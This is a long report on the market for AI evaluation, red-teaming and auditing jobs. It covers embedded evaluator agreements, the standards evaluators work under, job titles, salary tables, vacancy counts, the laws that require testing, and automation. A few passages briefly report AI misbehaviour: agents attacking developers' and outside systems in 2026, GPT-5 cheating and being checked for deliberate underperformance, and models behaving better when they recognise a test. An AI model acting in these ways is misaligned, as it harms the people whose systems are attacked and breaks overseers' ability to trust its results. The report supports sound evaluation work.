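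Under the agreements, OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part in assessing it, and can object on grounds of security, confidentiality or conflict of interest. The protocols also provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which could limit how easily people move between an assessor and a developer. OpenAI pays for the computing and provides equipment and desks, but it does not pay Transluce or its staff for the six-week pilot. A larger programme on those terms would need donors to pay the salaries. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

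### The AI Evaluator Forum and shared standards

Two assessors can start work at the same developer within weeks of each other under different rules, so a reader comparing their reports needs to know what each was allowed to see and publish. The AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for outside evaluators, has tried to address this with its first standard, AEF-1, which covers the minimum operating conditions for an evaluation. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the terms of its pilot in its final report.

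Such a standard gives a small organisation something to point to in negotiations. An evaluator that asks for the right to disclose redactions has more leverage if others ask for it too, because the developer cannot simply turn to a more compliant competitor. The standard also makes it easier to tell an independent assessor from a contractor, which job titles don't do. But Transluce used AEF-1 and still accepted a ban on publishing results about internal models. The standard makes such a restriction visible and doesn't prevent a developer from insisting on it.

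AEF-1 competes with OpenAI's seven principles and a set that Apollo Research published in September. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims, that evaluators try to verify or disprove them, and that the results be public. The approach draws on independent auditing in other high-stakes industries. It matters who writes the rules that the field adopts, because a developer will naturally give more weight to secrecy and time for repairs, while an evaluator will give more to access and publication, which also create more work for evaluators.

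Shared software has probably done more than any of these documents to make evaluation a trade that people can practise at different employers. In November 2024, Apollo announced that it was adopting AISI's Inspect framework. An engineer who learned to build tests at either organisation could then do much the same work at the other.

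## Job titles, skills and pay from 2023 to 2026

Experience with AISI's Inspect software is also useful at other employers. METR wanted an engineer to run Inspect on its servers, and Anthropic's 2025 advert for a *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (RSP Evaluations)* lists it among the tools a strong candidate might know. But employers in the field advertise for biosecurity specialists, penetration testers, data scientists and programme managers too, and most of these people couldn't do each other's jobs.

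Job advertisements describe the employer's preferred candidate, so they may overstate the qualifications needed to be hired. METR, Anthropic and Apollo all encourage people to apply even if they don't meet every requirement.

### The vacancies of 2023 and 2024

METR advertised for a *Generalist Software Engineer, Web Dev and ML focus* in 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals. Its staff had built an interface in which a model worked through a task in steps. At each step the model proposed several actions, and either a person or the model chose one. Contractors could add their own options and rate the model's. The new engineer would improve the interface, automate parts of the process and build ways to see where models got stuck. ARC Evals warned applicants that Barnes had limited experience as a manager and that they might have to throw away much of their work.

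By the end of the year the group had become METR. Its *Engineering Lead* posting offered about $250,000 to $400,000 to run its testing platform and manage the engineers who expanded it. Its *Research Assistant* posting offered $108,000 for a full-time remote job reading transcripts of agents at work, noting their mistakes and sorting these into broad types of failure. For the assistant job, METR wanted strong scripting skills, a good understanding of language models and the patience to review a lot of data by hand, but it set no minimum experience.

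OpenAI offered $200,000 to $370,000 plus equity for each of its first two Preparedness posts. The *Research Engineer, Preparedness* would look for new risks and build evaluations of them, and needed experience in machine-learning engineering or another relevant technical field. The *National Security Threat Researcher* needed hands-on experience of preventing national security threats, preferably in cybersecurity, but only "familiarity" with software engineering.

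In 2024 METR offered research engineers $180,000 to $420,000 to produce test tasks, run evaluations and study how different elicitation methods changed the results. It required research scientists to have played a major part in at least one machine-learning project. METR also offered $209,000 to $555,000 for a generalist to recruit and lead a team that would produce test tasks, and suggested that former company founders might suit the job.

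### How the work changed

Early AI testing roles already called for specialists and engineers, not just generalists who chatted with models. Many of the part-timers who tested GPT-4 in conversation were specialists. ARC Evals' salaried engineers were already working on agent tasks, and OpenAI wanted a security specialist for one of its first two Preparedness posts. METR was looking for someone to manage the production of tests in 2024, two years before AISI advertised for a programme manager in cyber and autonomous systems.

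The scale of testing changed. Anthropic's evaluation engineers in 2025 built systems that could run thousands of variants of a test, and one project cut evaluation time from days to minutes. In 2026 METR told applicants that it did not yet run its evaluations with the speed, scale and reliability needed for a formal role in regulation. It wanted its new evaluation staff to help it reach that standard.

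Employers also divided the work into more specialized jobs. The tasks in OpenAI's January 2026 vacancy for a *Researcher, Preparedness* are nearly the same as those of the 2023 research engineer, but OpenAI now advertised separate posts alongside it. The *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks* would build evaluations in one field and be responsible for their scientific validity. The *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* post concerned AI systems that improve themselves. The *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* would work out how severe harms could arise and check that the evaluations covered them, which is closer to risk analysis than to engineering.

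With the cyber researcher and data scientist described below, that makes at least six Preparedness posts in 2026, compared with two in October 2023. OpenAI may not have filled them all, but the team was evidently trying to recruit more widely than its few announced appointments suggest. In November, the advertisement for the cyber post still mentioned a Preparedness team, four months after OpenAI reportedly disbanded it. This gives some support to OpenAI's denial, though companies don't always update old advertisements.

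Statistical work became a separate job. OpenAI described its *Data Scientist, Preparedness* role as going "beyond 'running evals'". The data scientist would find out why safeguards blocked harmless requests or missed dangerous ones, and track whether the safeguards improved or worsened over time. OpenAI wanted significant experience in a high-stakes field such as security or fraud, and strongly preferred people who had worked with cybersecurity data.

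Incident investigation is the clearest addition, and nothing in METR's 2023 vacancies resembles it. METR advertised for a *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* in late August 2026, after AI agents had attacked developers' own systems and outside organisations. The investigator would spend up to several weeks at a time embedded at a developer, probably with one to four colleagues, reconstructing what an agent had done. METR wanted someone who had investigated severe security breaches from start to finish, and also welcomed experience in law enforcement or in investigating transport or chemical accidents.

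Several posts from 2025 and 2026 don't fit a trend towards specialists. OpenAI expects experience in deep learning for its *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* post, but lists knowledge of cybersecurity as only "nice to have". The job is mostly designing safeguards against misuse, though it includes testing them. Anthropic told applicants for its 2025 evaluation post that they didn't need expertise in any particular risk. In 2026 it wanted an autonomy engineer for work that involves more invention than measurement, including connecting Claude to robots and other hardware, building agents that behave like adversaries, and building other agents to defeat them.

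### One occupation or several?

It is hard to tell from job titles what the work involves. Anthropic, the AI Security Institute (AISI), Apollo, METR and the US institute all use "research engineer" and "research scientist". METR, Apollo and the US institute also use "member of technical staff", while OpenAI mostly uses "researcher". AISI explains its titles. Its research scientists usually choose the questions and are responsible for the conclusions, and its research engineers build the systems the experiments need. Staff can do both or alternate.

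"Red team" is the most misleading label, because three employers use it for jobs so different that few people could qualify for all of them. At AISI it means machine-learning researchers who write software to attack safeguards. Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) is for a penetration tester with a public record of discoveries, who would attack the company's products in the ways a criminal might, including payment fraud and account manipulation. OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* requires at least eight years of technical experience with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The specialist would lead biology red-teaming and run the programmes that pay outsiders to find weaknesses.

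OpenAI also pays differently for its biology jobs. It gave a salary range of $158,400 to $320,000 for the red-teaming specialist, a veteran of the field, and $310,000 to $460,000 for the biological and chemical risks researcher, who builds the evaluations. Location may explain part of the gap, since the specialist can work remotely anywhere in the United States. Still, OpenAI appears to pay more for machine-learning skills than for long experience with biological threats.

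Employers give different titles to the people who build and run evaluations but look for much the same skills. METR's evaluation post, Anthropic's 2025 post and Apollo Research's *Research Scientist/Engineer (Evaluations)* all call for a strong programmer who works fast, automates slow tasks and can spot something odd in a transcript. Apollo's recruit would read thousands of transcripts to look for behaviour that nobody had noticed before. People from older professions, including security testing, forensics, biosecurity and data analysis, have also started to work on AI models.

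Programme managers also come from outside. The AI Security Institute pays its *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* on the same scale as its red-teamers, so it does not rank organising the research below doing it.

| Post | Main tasks | Experience and knowledge sought | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, National Security Threat Researcher, 2023 | Designing evaluations of security risks | Threat prevention, preferably in cybersecurity | San Francisco |
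| METR, Research Assistant, December 2023 | Reading transcripts, building and testing tasks | Scripting and knowledge of language models | Remote |
| METR, Evaluation Execution, 2026 | Running tests on new models and reporting the results | Strong software engineering | Berkeley |
| METR, Cyberforensics, August 2026 | Investigating incidents inside developers | Severe security breaches, cloud systems | Berkeley, with some flexibility |
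| AISI, Misuse Red Team, September 2026 | Automating attacks on safeguards | Research on language models, publications | London or another British government office |
| AISI, Technical Programme Manager, August 2026 | Planning research and removing obstacles | Managing technical programmes, fluency in AI | London or another British government office |
| Anthropic, Frontier Red Team (Cyber), 2026 | Building defences and measuring hacking ability | Deep security expertise | San Francisco |
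| Anthropic, Red Team Engineer, July 2026 | Attacking the company's products | Penetration testing, published findings | San Francisco, or remote with travel |
| OpenAI, Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist, 2026 | Leading biological red-teaming, managing bounties | Eight years with weapons-related risks | San Francisco, Seattle or remote in the US |
| OpenAI, Data Scientist, 2026 | Measuring how well safeguards work | Data analysis in a high-stakes field | San Francisco |
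| Apollo, Research Scientist/Engineer, February 2026 | Testing unreleased models, automating the tests | Python engineering and data analysis | London |

### What the jobs pay

The salaries below are annual and in the currency of the advertisement. In May 2026, £1 was worth about $1.34.

| Post | Date | Advertised salary | On top of salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, both first Preparedness posts | Late 2023 | $200,000–$370,000 | Equity |
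| METR, Engineering Lead | Late 2023 | About $250,000–$400,000 | No equity |
| METR, Research Assistant | December 2023 | $108,000 | No equity |
| METR, research engineer | 2024 | $180,000–$420,000 | No equity |
| Anthropic, RSP Evaluations | 2025 | $280,000–$425,000 | Equity, amount not stated |
| US institute, Agent Security | February 2026 | $121,785–$197,200 | Bonuses, up to a total of about $250,000 |
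| Apollo, Research Scientist/Engineer | February 2026 | £100,000–£200,000 | Equity |
| Anthropic, Frontier Red Team (Cyber) | Early 2026 | $320,000–$850,000, later $320,000–$485,000 | Equity, amount not stated |
| OpenAI, Researcher, Preparedness | June 2026 | $310,000–$460,000 | Equity |
| METR, Evaluation Execution | 2026 | $286,000–$503,000 | No equity |
| OpenAI, Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist | 2026 | $158,400–$320,000 | Equity |
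| OpenAI, Data Scientist, Preparedness | 2026 | $347,000–$400,000 | Equity |
| OpenAI, Threat Modeler, Preparedness | 2026 | $325,000 | Equity |
| Anthropic, Red Team Engineer | July 2026 | $320,000–$405,000 | Equity, amount not stated |
| METR, Cyberforensics | August 2026 | $402,048–$578,583 | No equity |
| AISI, both posts | August–September 2026 | £65,000–£145,000 | Employer pension contribution |
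| OpenAI, cybersecurity researcher | November 2026 | $380,000–$500,000 | Equity |

The £145,000 is the most AISI pays anyone below its senior leaders, according to The New York Times, and was worth about $195,000 in May. At the top level, the base salary is £74,605 and a "technical allowance" supplies the other £70,395. AISI pays a pension contribution of 28.97% on the base alone, so the contribution for a tester on £145,000 is about £21,600 a year, or 15% of the full salary.

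Salaries for ordinary US federal staff were capped at $195,200 in 2025, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood for the America First Policy Institute. Awards and bonuses could raise total pay to $250,600, so the usual figure of $250,000 for the federal ceiling refers to total pay rather than salary. The government's personnel office can let particular posts exceed that limit, but without an exception, even a federal tester with the largest possible bonus would earn about $35,000 less than METR's lowest-paid evaluator.

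The British and American government salary limits are almost the same in dollars. Both institutes surely lose recruits because of low pay, but pay can't explain much of the difference in their size.

### Why the ranges are not like for like

METR and OpenAI appear to pay similar salaries, but METR is a nonprofit and has no shares to offer. The midpoint of METR's salary range for evaluators is about $394,000, and the midpoint for OpenAI's general Preparedness researcher is $385,000. These figures support METR's statement to applicants that its base salaries are competitive with those of top AI labs. OpenAI's *Security Researcher, Agentic AI Threats* (2026) lists equity and any performance bonus in addition to a base salary of $293,000 to $405,000.

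That equity can be worth far more than the salary. The New York Times reported in May that Anthropic might soon be worth $900 billion, up from about $4 billion at the start of 2023. Shares an employee received at the earlier price would have risen in value by a factor of up to 225, before accounting for any new shares the company issued. Someone who joined in 2026 would get shares at a much higher price, with less room to grow. Two people with the same job and salary may have very different total pay, depending on when they started.

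Government recruits may have to give up equity as well as salary. Salvador and colleagues write that industry experts hesitate to join the federal government because they would have to sell most of their shares in private technology companies. They also say that the median software engineer in the industry earns over $500,000, a figure from Levels.fyi, a website of self-reported pay. Levels.fyi normally counts shares as pay, so comparing its figure with a federal salary exaggerates the gap in cash.

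Comparing salaries alone can miss a pay rise that comes as equity. Apollo's October 2025 listing for an *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* offered £100,000 to £200,000 and did not mention equity. By February 2026 Apollo had become a company that could issue shares, and it offered the same salary plus equity for similar work.

Anthropic's $850,000 maximum for cyber researchers presumably applied to the most senior candidates, who would set the research strategy. Anthropic had cut the maximum to $485,000 by April, perhaps because it no longer wanted anyone at that level. Neither maximum shows what a typical recruit earned. METR may also pay some researchers more than its stated maximum. An AISI salary buys more in Salford, where some staff may be able to work, than a slightly larger one does in San Francisco.

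### Has pay risen?

Jobs whose duties changed little give the best evidence of how pay changed. OpenAI's general Preparedness job had almost the same duties in 2023 and 2026. By June 2026, according to OpenAI, its minimum salary had risen by 55% and its maximum by 24%. METR's minimum salary for research engineers rose by 59% between 2024 and 2026, and its maximum by 20%, although the job had shifted from designing tests towards running them.

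In both cases the minimum salary rose much faster than the maximum. Either these employers began to pay junior staff much more, or they stopped hiring juniors for these jobs. If they stopped hiring juniors, pay for someone with the same experience would have risen less than the minimum did.

Changes within 2026 are harder to explain that way. METR advertised its general research post at $250,000 to $450,000 in March and later raised the range by 12% to 14%. OpenAI offered $295,000 to $445,000 for its cyber researcher post in May and $380,000 to $500,000 by November, a 29% increase in the minimum. Competition for these skills probably increased within a few months, which would fit with the year's cyber incidents.

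Pay did not rise everywhere. METR offered its 2024 production manager up to $555,000, more than the top of its 2026 range for evaluators. The minimum pay for OpenAI's biosafety specialist was lower than for either of the company's 2023 posts.

### Ways in for newcomers

Fourteen of the 2026 posts have detailed enough requirements to compare: four at OpenAI, three each at Anthropic and METR, and two each at AISI and Apollo. They cover most kinds of work in the field but are not a random sample.

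Three of the fourteen jobs require a minimum number of years of experience: eight for OpenAI's biosafety specialist and METR's cloud engineer, and seven for Apollo Research's *Software Engineer (Infrastructure)*. Another eight ask for relevant experience without giving a number. A newcomer might realistically get one of the remaining three, but only if they can already program well. Apollo's evaluation job is the only one advertised as requiring no formal background or industry experience, and Apollo welcomes self-taught applicants. AISI will hire junior red-teamers, but it looks for hands-on research with language models and a record of publications. METR wants strong engineers as evaluators but doesn't require qualifications or a set number of years of experience.

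METR's 2023 research assistant job was easier to get, and assistants learned partly by reading transcripts. In 2026 METR wanted its cyberforensics staff to build software that uses language models to sort transcripts, because a single incident can involve tens of thousands of actions. If employers automate most of this reading, beginners will lose one of the simpler tasks they used to learn from.

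Short contracts are another way into the field. METR's *Contractor Software Engineers* offered $100 an hour, plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour, to people who would attempt its test tasks for comparison with models. The work was remote and open to applicants worldwide. METR judged them on a sample task and did not require credentials. The minimum commitment was only 16 hours, which comes to $1,600 at the basic rate.

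Location is a further obstacle, since most of the permanent jobs are in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Anthropic requires recruits to its Frontier Red Team to move to San Francisco before they start. Citizenship is less of a barrier elsewhere than at the US institute. Anthropic and Apollo sponsor visas, METR can probably do so, and AISI may be able to take people of any nationality. But AISI's programme manager needs a security clearance that normally requires five years' residence in Britain.

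Practical tests give people without impressive careers a chance to compete. Apollo's selection process includes a take-home exercise of about two and a half hours and three technical interviews based on the job's work. It has none of the general coding puzzles common in software hiring. Apollo advises candidates to prepare by building their own evaluations in Inspect.

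## The size of demand, its causes and what could reduce it

No one seems to have published a yearly count of evaluation and red-teaming jobs across all employers. Several people have counted AI safety jobs in general, but each used a different definition, so adding their totals together would be meaningless.

### Counts of staff

The broadest count comes from a volunteer who listed AI safety organisations, visited their websites and estimated how many full-time staff each had. By this count, the field grew from about 400 people in 2022 to about 1,100 in September 2025, and its technical staff doubled from 300 to 600.

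In the 2025 list, three organisations made up the whole "evals" category: AISI with 50 technical staff, METR with 31 and Apollo with 19. One volunteer estimated all three figures in the same way, so they can reasonably be added together. The total is 100, or about a sixth of the technical field. The volunteer gave 2023 as the founding year of all three, which leaves out METR's first year as ARC Evals.

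The list has no separate figure for testers at AI developers, who may outnumber the specialists. It also missed many Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety without calling it that. The volunteer had put one university centre at 10 people, but a researcher there replied that 18 would be closer.

Estimates for developers vary even more. The volunteer gave OpenAI 15 technical safety staff and 10 in governance. Six months later, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, counted about 373 people focused on AI safety at four developers, or 3.4% of their employees, with around 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, according to a second-hand summary on the website Mentat. Olson probably used a much broader definition, which may have included staff who work on misuse and user protection, since OpenAI is unlikely to have hired 175 safety staff in six months.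 Neither figure shows how many of OpenAI's staff test models.

### Counts of vacancies

The longest run of job data comes from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs a job board. Its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* gives an average of 63 AI-related posts a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, an increase of 67%. Numbers climbed during 2023, levelled off in 2024 and reached a new high in January 2025. The staff list only jobs that they think could help reduce the largest risks from AI. They say that they have become better at finding such jobs, which may explain some of the increase, and that they probably know nonprofits better than companies.

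*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* analyses the same board from March 2023 to March 2026. If both analyses selected posts in the same way, subtracting the posts implied by the earlier averages leaves roughly 120 a month from January 2025 onwards, only about 15% more than in 2024.

The board tags each post by skill but has no "evaluation" tag, so it cannot be used to count testing jobs by year. Of the 645 posts at AI developers, 49% were tagged information security and 37% research. AISI accounted for 215 posts, more than half of all posts from public institutions. It had only about 200 employees in June 2026, so it may have been replacing a fair number of leavers or advertising some jobs more than once.

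More direct evidence comes from a commercial job board for evaluation, red-teaming, alignment and model training, which collects vacancies every day from 94 companies. Its owner found that evaluation posts stayed up for a median of 47 days and red-team and safeguards posts for 52, compared with 19 for model-training posts. The owner thinks companies fill the training jobs mostly with people they already know. If so, testers are harder to find, although a post may also stay up for seven weeks because nobody has taken it down. These figures don't measure how many posts appear each year.

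Only one of the published figures covers the summer of 2026. InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026) reports that LinkedIn's chief executive told a conference that vacancies related to AI safety had grown by 91% in twelve months. LinkedIn's category is very broad, though, and the article's examples include a child-safety policy job at Google and a compliance job at Meta. General labour statistics are even less useful. The data behind Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026) count any posting that lists at least one AI skill as an AI job, so a few hundred testers would be too few to notice.

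### A shortage of staff and a surplus of applicants

Beth Barnes told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that METR could raise the money it needed and that the real limit was people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). METR then had 35 staff, and Barnes said she would ideally make the team many times larger. She had earlier told donors that fundraising also limited recruitment, so METR's finances had probably improved.

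The shortage is mainly of experienced people. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They said that employers lacked senior staff to supervise newcomers and so hired only people who needed little supervision. Some large organisations could have taken on more people but had internal limits on headcount. MATS did not try to quantify these impressions. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Conor Barnes, 2025) also surveyed leaders about the people they wanted and did not count every post.

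The market is harder for beginners. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) found 69 open posts at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June. Only about four (6%) were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026. Many of them will not want to test models, and the eight organisations exclude the big developers. Even so, an employer can report a shortage of staff in the same month that it rejects hundreds of applicants.

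### Did hiring follow developers' commitments?

Anthropic and OpenAI both set up testing teams before publishing their safety frameworks, so the frameworks can't have started the hiring. However, Anthropic later recruited engineers specifically to carry out its framework.

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and Elon Musk, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations replied with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter asked every frontier developer to host several evaluation organisations with different expertise and to let them keep full editorial control.

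By mid-November METR had six people at Anthropic, and Apollo had assigned six to OpenAI. Both seem to have used mostly existing staff, so the promises had created few new jobs by then. If the pilots become permanent, METR and Apollo will have to recruit or give up other research.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, found that sales and related work grew from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions within a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. The share of all other work fell, though the number of safety jobs could still have risen because both companies were growing fast. Even so, the shift makes it hard to argue that commitments to safety mainly drove their hiring.

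### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and the Code of Practice sets out one accepted way to comply. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mostly on disclosure. American lawmakers have debated mandatory audits since SB 1047, a California bill that failed in 2024. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) covers that debate through the later state and federal bills in the table.

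| Law or bill | Testing | Outside review | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers must evaluate models that pose systemic risk, including by attacking them | Companies that sign the Code must use independent evaluators, with exceptions | Duties began in August 2025 and enforcement in August 2026; signing the Code is voluntary |
| California, SB 53 | Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risk, and summarise the results for new frontier models | They must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but needn't use any | In force since January 2026 |
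| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers must publish and follow a similar safety framework | None required | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois | Depends on each company's own framework | Auditors check companies against their own promises | Passed in July 2026 |
| Massachusetts, Mass Wins Act | Catastrophic-risk evaluations about every four months | Independent bodies do these evaluations and an annual compliance audit | Before the state legislature |
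| US Congress, FRONTIER Act | Covers how companies monitor and reduce risk | Auditors judge whether the largest developers' practices are good enough | Introduced; unlikely to pass this Congress |

The first draft of New York's RAISE Act would have required companies to hire an outside auditor. The state removed that clause before the governor signed the bill, although it was the part most likely to have created jobs at third-party evaluators.

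One of the Code's exceptions lets a company go ahead without an independent evaluator if it looks early enough and still cannot find a qualified one. The exception is reasonable when the field is this small, but it means a shortage of evaluators weakens the rule that is supposed to create demand for them.

These rules took effect too late to explain the first three years of growth. AISI, METR, Apollo and the developers' teams were all recruiting in 2023, before any of them applied. Since then, legal duties have probably helped to keep testing staff in place at developers. OpenAI wrote a compliance document for California and the EU in May 2026, and METR's evaluation staff now write conclusions for regulators, but neither is evidence of a large round of hiring.

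Future laws could matter more. CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory audits. The Massachusetts bill is specific enough for a rough estimate of the staff it would need. METR spent about 27 person-weeks on its November report about Anthropic. Three evaluations of that size a year for each of five large developers would take 405 person-weeks, or nine full-time posts at 45 working weeks each. But METR's report dealt with only one subject, and assessments that also covered biology and hacking in similar depth might need three times as many people, or 27 posts. The annual compliance audits would require additional staff.

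Twenty-seven posts is a large number for this field, about the size of METR's entire technical staff. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that very few people could answer the technical questions and the related ones about how a company governs itself. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are drafting a federal bill that would have the government do some of the auditing until enough independent auditors exist.

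### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office is the clearest case of a law leading to jobs. The European Commission created it in 2024 to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and says the office can evaluate models, demand information from developers and impose sanctions.

The Office has had trouble recruiting. At the end of 2024, it advertised for a lead scientific adviser to focus on testing and evaluating models. Euronews (2025) reported that the post was still empty the following May, less than three months before the first duties for developers began. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the staff at more than 125, with 35 more planned by the end of the year and well over 100 responsibilities to cover. The Office had recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds. Its successes included hiring Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank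 RAND, as the first member of the AI Safety unit.

In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos led members of the European Parliament to ask whether the AI Office had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, answered that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That total was perhaps 15 more than the earlier count of "more than 125", though the Office had planned to add 35. AISI had over 100 technical staff that summer, while the Office's 40 may include lawyers and policy staff.

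The European Commission (2026) opened another recruitment round in July, mainly for the AI Safety unit and the unit that handles regulation and compliance. Applications were due by 8 September for one-year contracts in Brussels, extendable to six years in total. Forkast, a trade publication, reported that the Office wanted 40 contract staff and would then have about 165 people. Forkast seems to have added 40 to the old figure of 125. Starting from Virkkunen's figure of 140, the total would be 180 if the Office filled every post and nobody left. The Office was also recruiting legal officers and paralegals, so many of the 40 won't be testers.

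The law created the posts, but applications closed five weeks after the Office's enforcement powers took effect, so the Office was not fully staffed on that day.

### More capable models, and the incidents of 2026

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) gives the best measure of how fast the models have changed. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's mostly software tasks, time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

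Employment grew far more slowly. AISI's technical staff took about 14 months to double, and METR's whole staff took well over two years, so jobs do not grow in simple proportion to capability. But more capable models do change the type of person employers want. After Mythos Preview, AISI and Anthropic put more of their effort into cybersecurity, and OpenAI raised its pay for cyber researchers later that year.

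Capable models lead to evaluation jobs only when somebody decides to fund the work, as the British government did. The US institute had the same models to evaluate as AISI but still stopped hiring.

Security incidents had a quicker and more visible effect. METR was advertising for incident investigators the month after the Hugging Face breach. InternetUA reports LinkedIn figures showing that vacancies for AI forensic analysts rose by 169% in a year. The number of vacancies may well have been very small to begin with, and nine months of that year came before the breach. Barnes told Business Insider that companies, government bodies and even religious groups had asked METR to help them understand and test AI.

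Improving model capability and security incidents are hard to separate as causes of demand, since a weaker model could not have broken into anyone's systems. Employers can put off hiring for another quarter when models improve gradually, but not after a break-in. Even so, few jobs are known to have followed the breach, and much of the response at OpenAI and AISI was existing staff rebuilding test environments.

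### Will automation replace testers?

METR was already using AI to check AI in 2025, when it had a second model review GPT-5's reasoning during its evaluation of GPT-5. According to METR's *June-August 2025 Progress Report* (2025), the review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

Automation could replace routine testers because their work is repetitive. They run the same tasks on each new model, read long transcripts and try small variations on an attack. Models can already do much of this, as Anthropic's automated red-teaming system showed. If the managers MATS interviewed are right to expect less demand for junior technical staff within two to five years, beginners' jobs will be the first to go.

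But automated tests need people to design them and check that they work. MATS's interviewees found that senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than junior ones, because they could recognise and correct badly designed code. A bad evaluation may be harder to recognise than bad code, because it still produces a score. An AI reviewer can also share the blind spots of the model it reviews, particularly if the same company trained both. In the GPT-5 case, METR used an automated review and also asked OpenAI a list of questions to find out whether the results could be misleading. People had to write those questions and weigh the answers.

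The total number of jobs depends on how much testing employers want, so neither argument is enough to predict it. If automation lets each tester do five times as much, employment falls unless demand for tests grows at least fivefold. At METR, demand has kept up so far, and the staff grew even as better software let them run far more tests.

Senior designers and investigators will probably gain, and junior testers will probably lose. If employers stop training beginners, they will eventually have nobody to promote, since most of today's senior evaluators were junior ones a few years ago.

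### Dependence on a few payers, and on politics

METR depends on donors and Apollo now has investors. An evaluator of 35 people could shrink quickly if one large supporter withdrew. That risk is modest for METR at the moment, if Barnes is right that staff are scarcer than money.

Efforts to make evaluators more independent could also reduce their income. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would bar embedded evaluators from having other significant commercial business with frontier developers, and from accepting any payment that depends on their findings. An organisation that followed these conditions could still charge an ordinary fee, but it could not build a large software or consulting business with the few companies that are its most obvious customers.

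*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators and provide funding that did not come from the company under test. The Federation argues that safety claims now rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on outside assessors that they choose. A clearinghouse would give evaluators steadier work, but if a government or donor closed it, every organisation it had accredited would suffer.

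Politics is probably the larger danger. It has probably already contributed to one US employer's hiring stop, and evaluators outside government are exposed too. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes attacks on some of them for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use their money and careers to do as much good as possible. Many people who test frontier models came to the work through that movement. If officials decided that such ties disqualified an evaluator, the audits might go to consulting firms such as Accenture, which already evaluates models for Anthropic. The number of jobs might not fall, but different people would hold them.

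### When tests stop working

Models are also getting harder to test. Many now score so highly on existing benchmarks that the results no longer distinguish between them, Axios reported in July. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* says that auditors' methods are developing more slowly than the systems they examine.

Harder tests cost more, mainly because people have to attempt them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of an evaluator who wants 50 new tasks that each take a skilled person 32 hours, with two people attempting each one. The attempts would take 50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours of specialist time, which could easily cost more than $1 million, excluding the cost of writing the tasks.

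At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. To keep pace, the evaluator would need 320-hour tasks twelve months later. Human attempts at these would take 32,000 hours and cost more than $10 million, over twice what METR sought for any one of its main areas of work in 2026. No evaluator could afford to pay contractors for that much work for long. One person would also need two months to finish a task, when a developer may allow a week for the whole test.

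Human comparisons are losing some of their value. METR reported in November that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Once a model outperforms the people it is compared with, their times can't show by how much. Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, and those tasks need expert judges.

Models that recognise a test and behave better during it could raise or lower demand for evaluators. Evaluators can respond with more realistic simulations, which take more work to build and would add jobs. A developer or a government might equally conclude that testing has become poor value and spend the money on monitoring models in daily use or studying what happens inside them, which would move people out of evaluation jobs.

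Some of the work is moving towards auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for auditors who examine confidential evidence and publish their conclusions, as auditors do in other industries. METR's staff have already worked in much this way at Anthropic. Someone who has audited a bank might be better suited to this work than an evaluator hired in 2023 to build tasks for a model.
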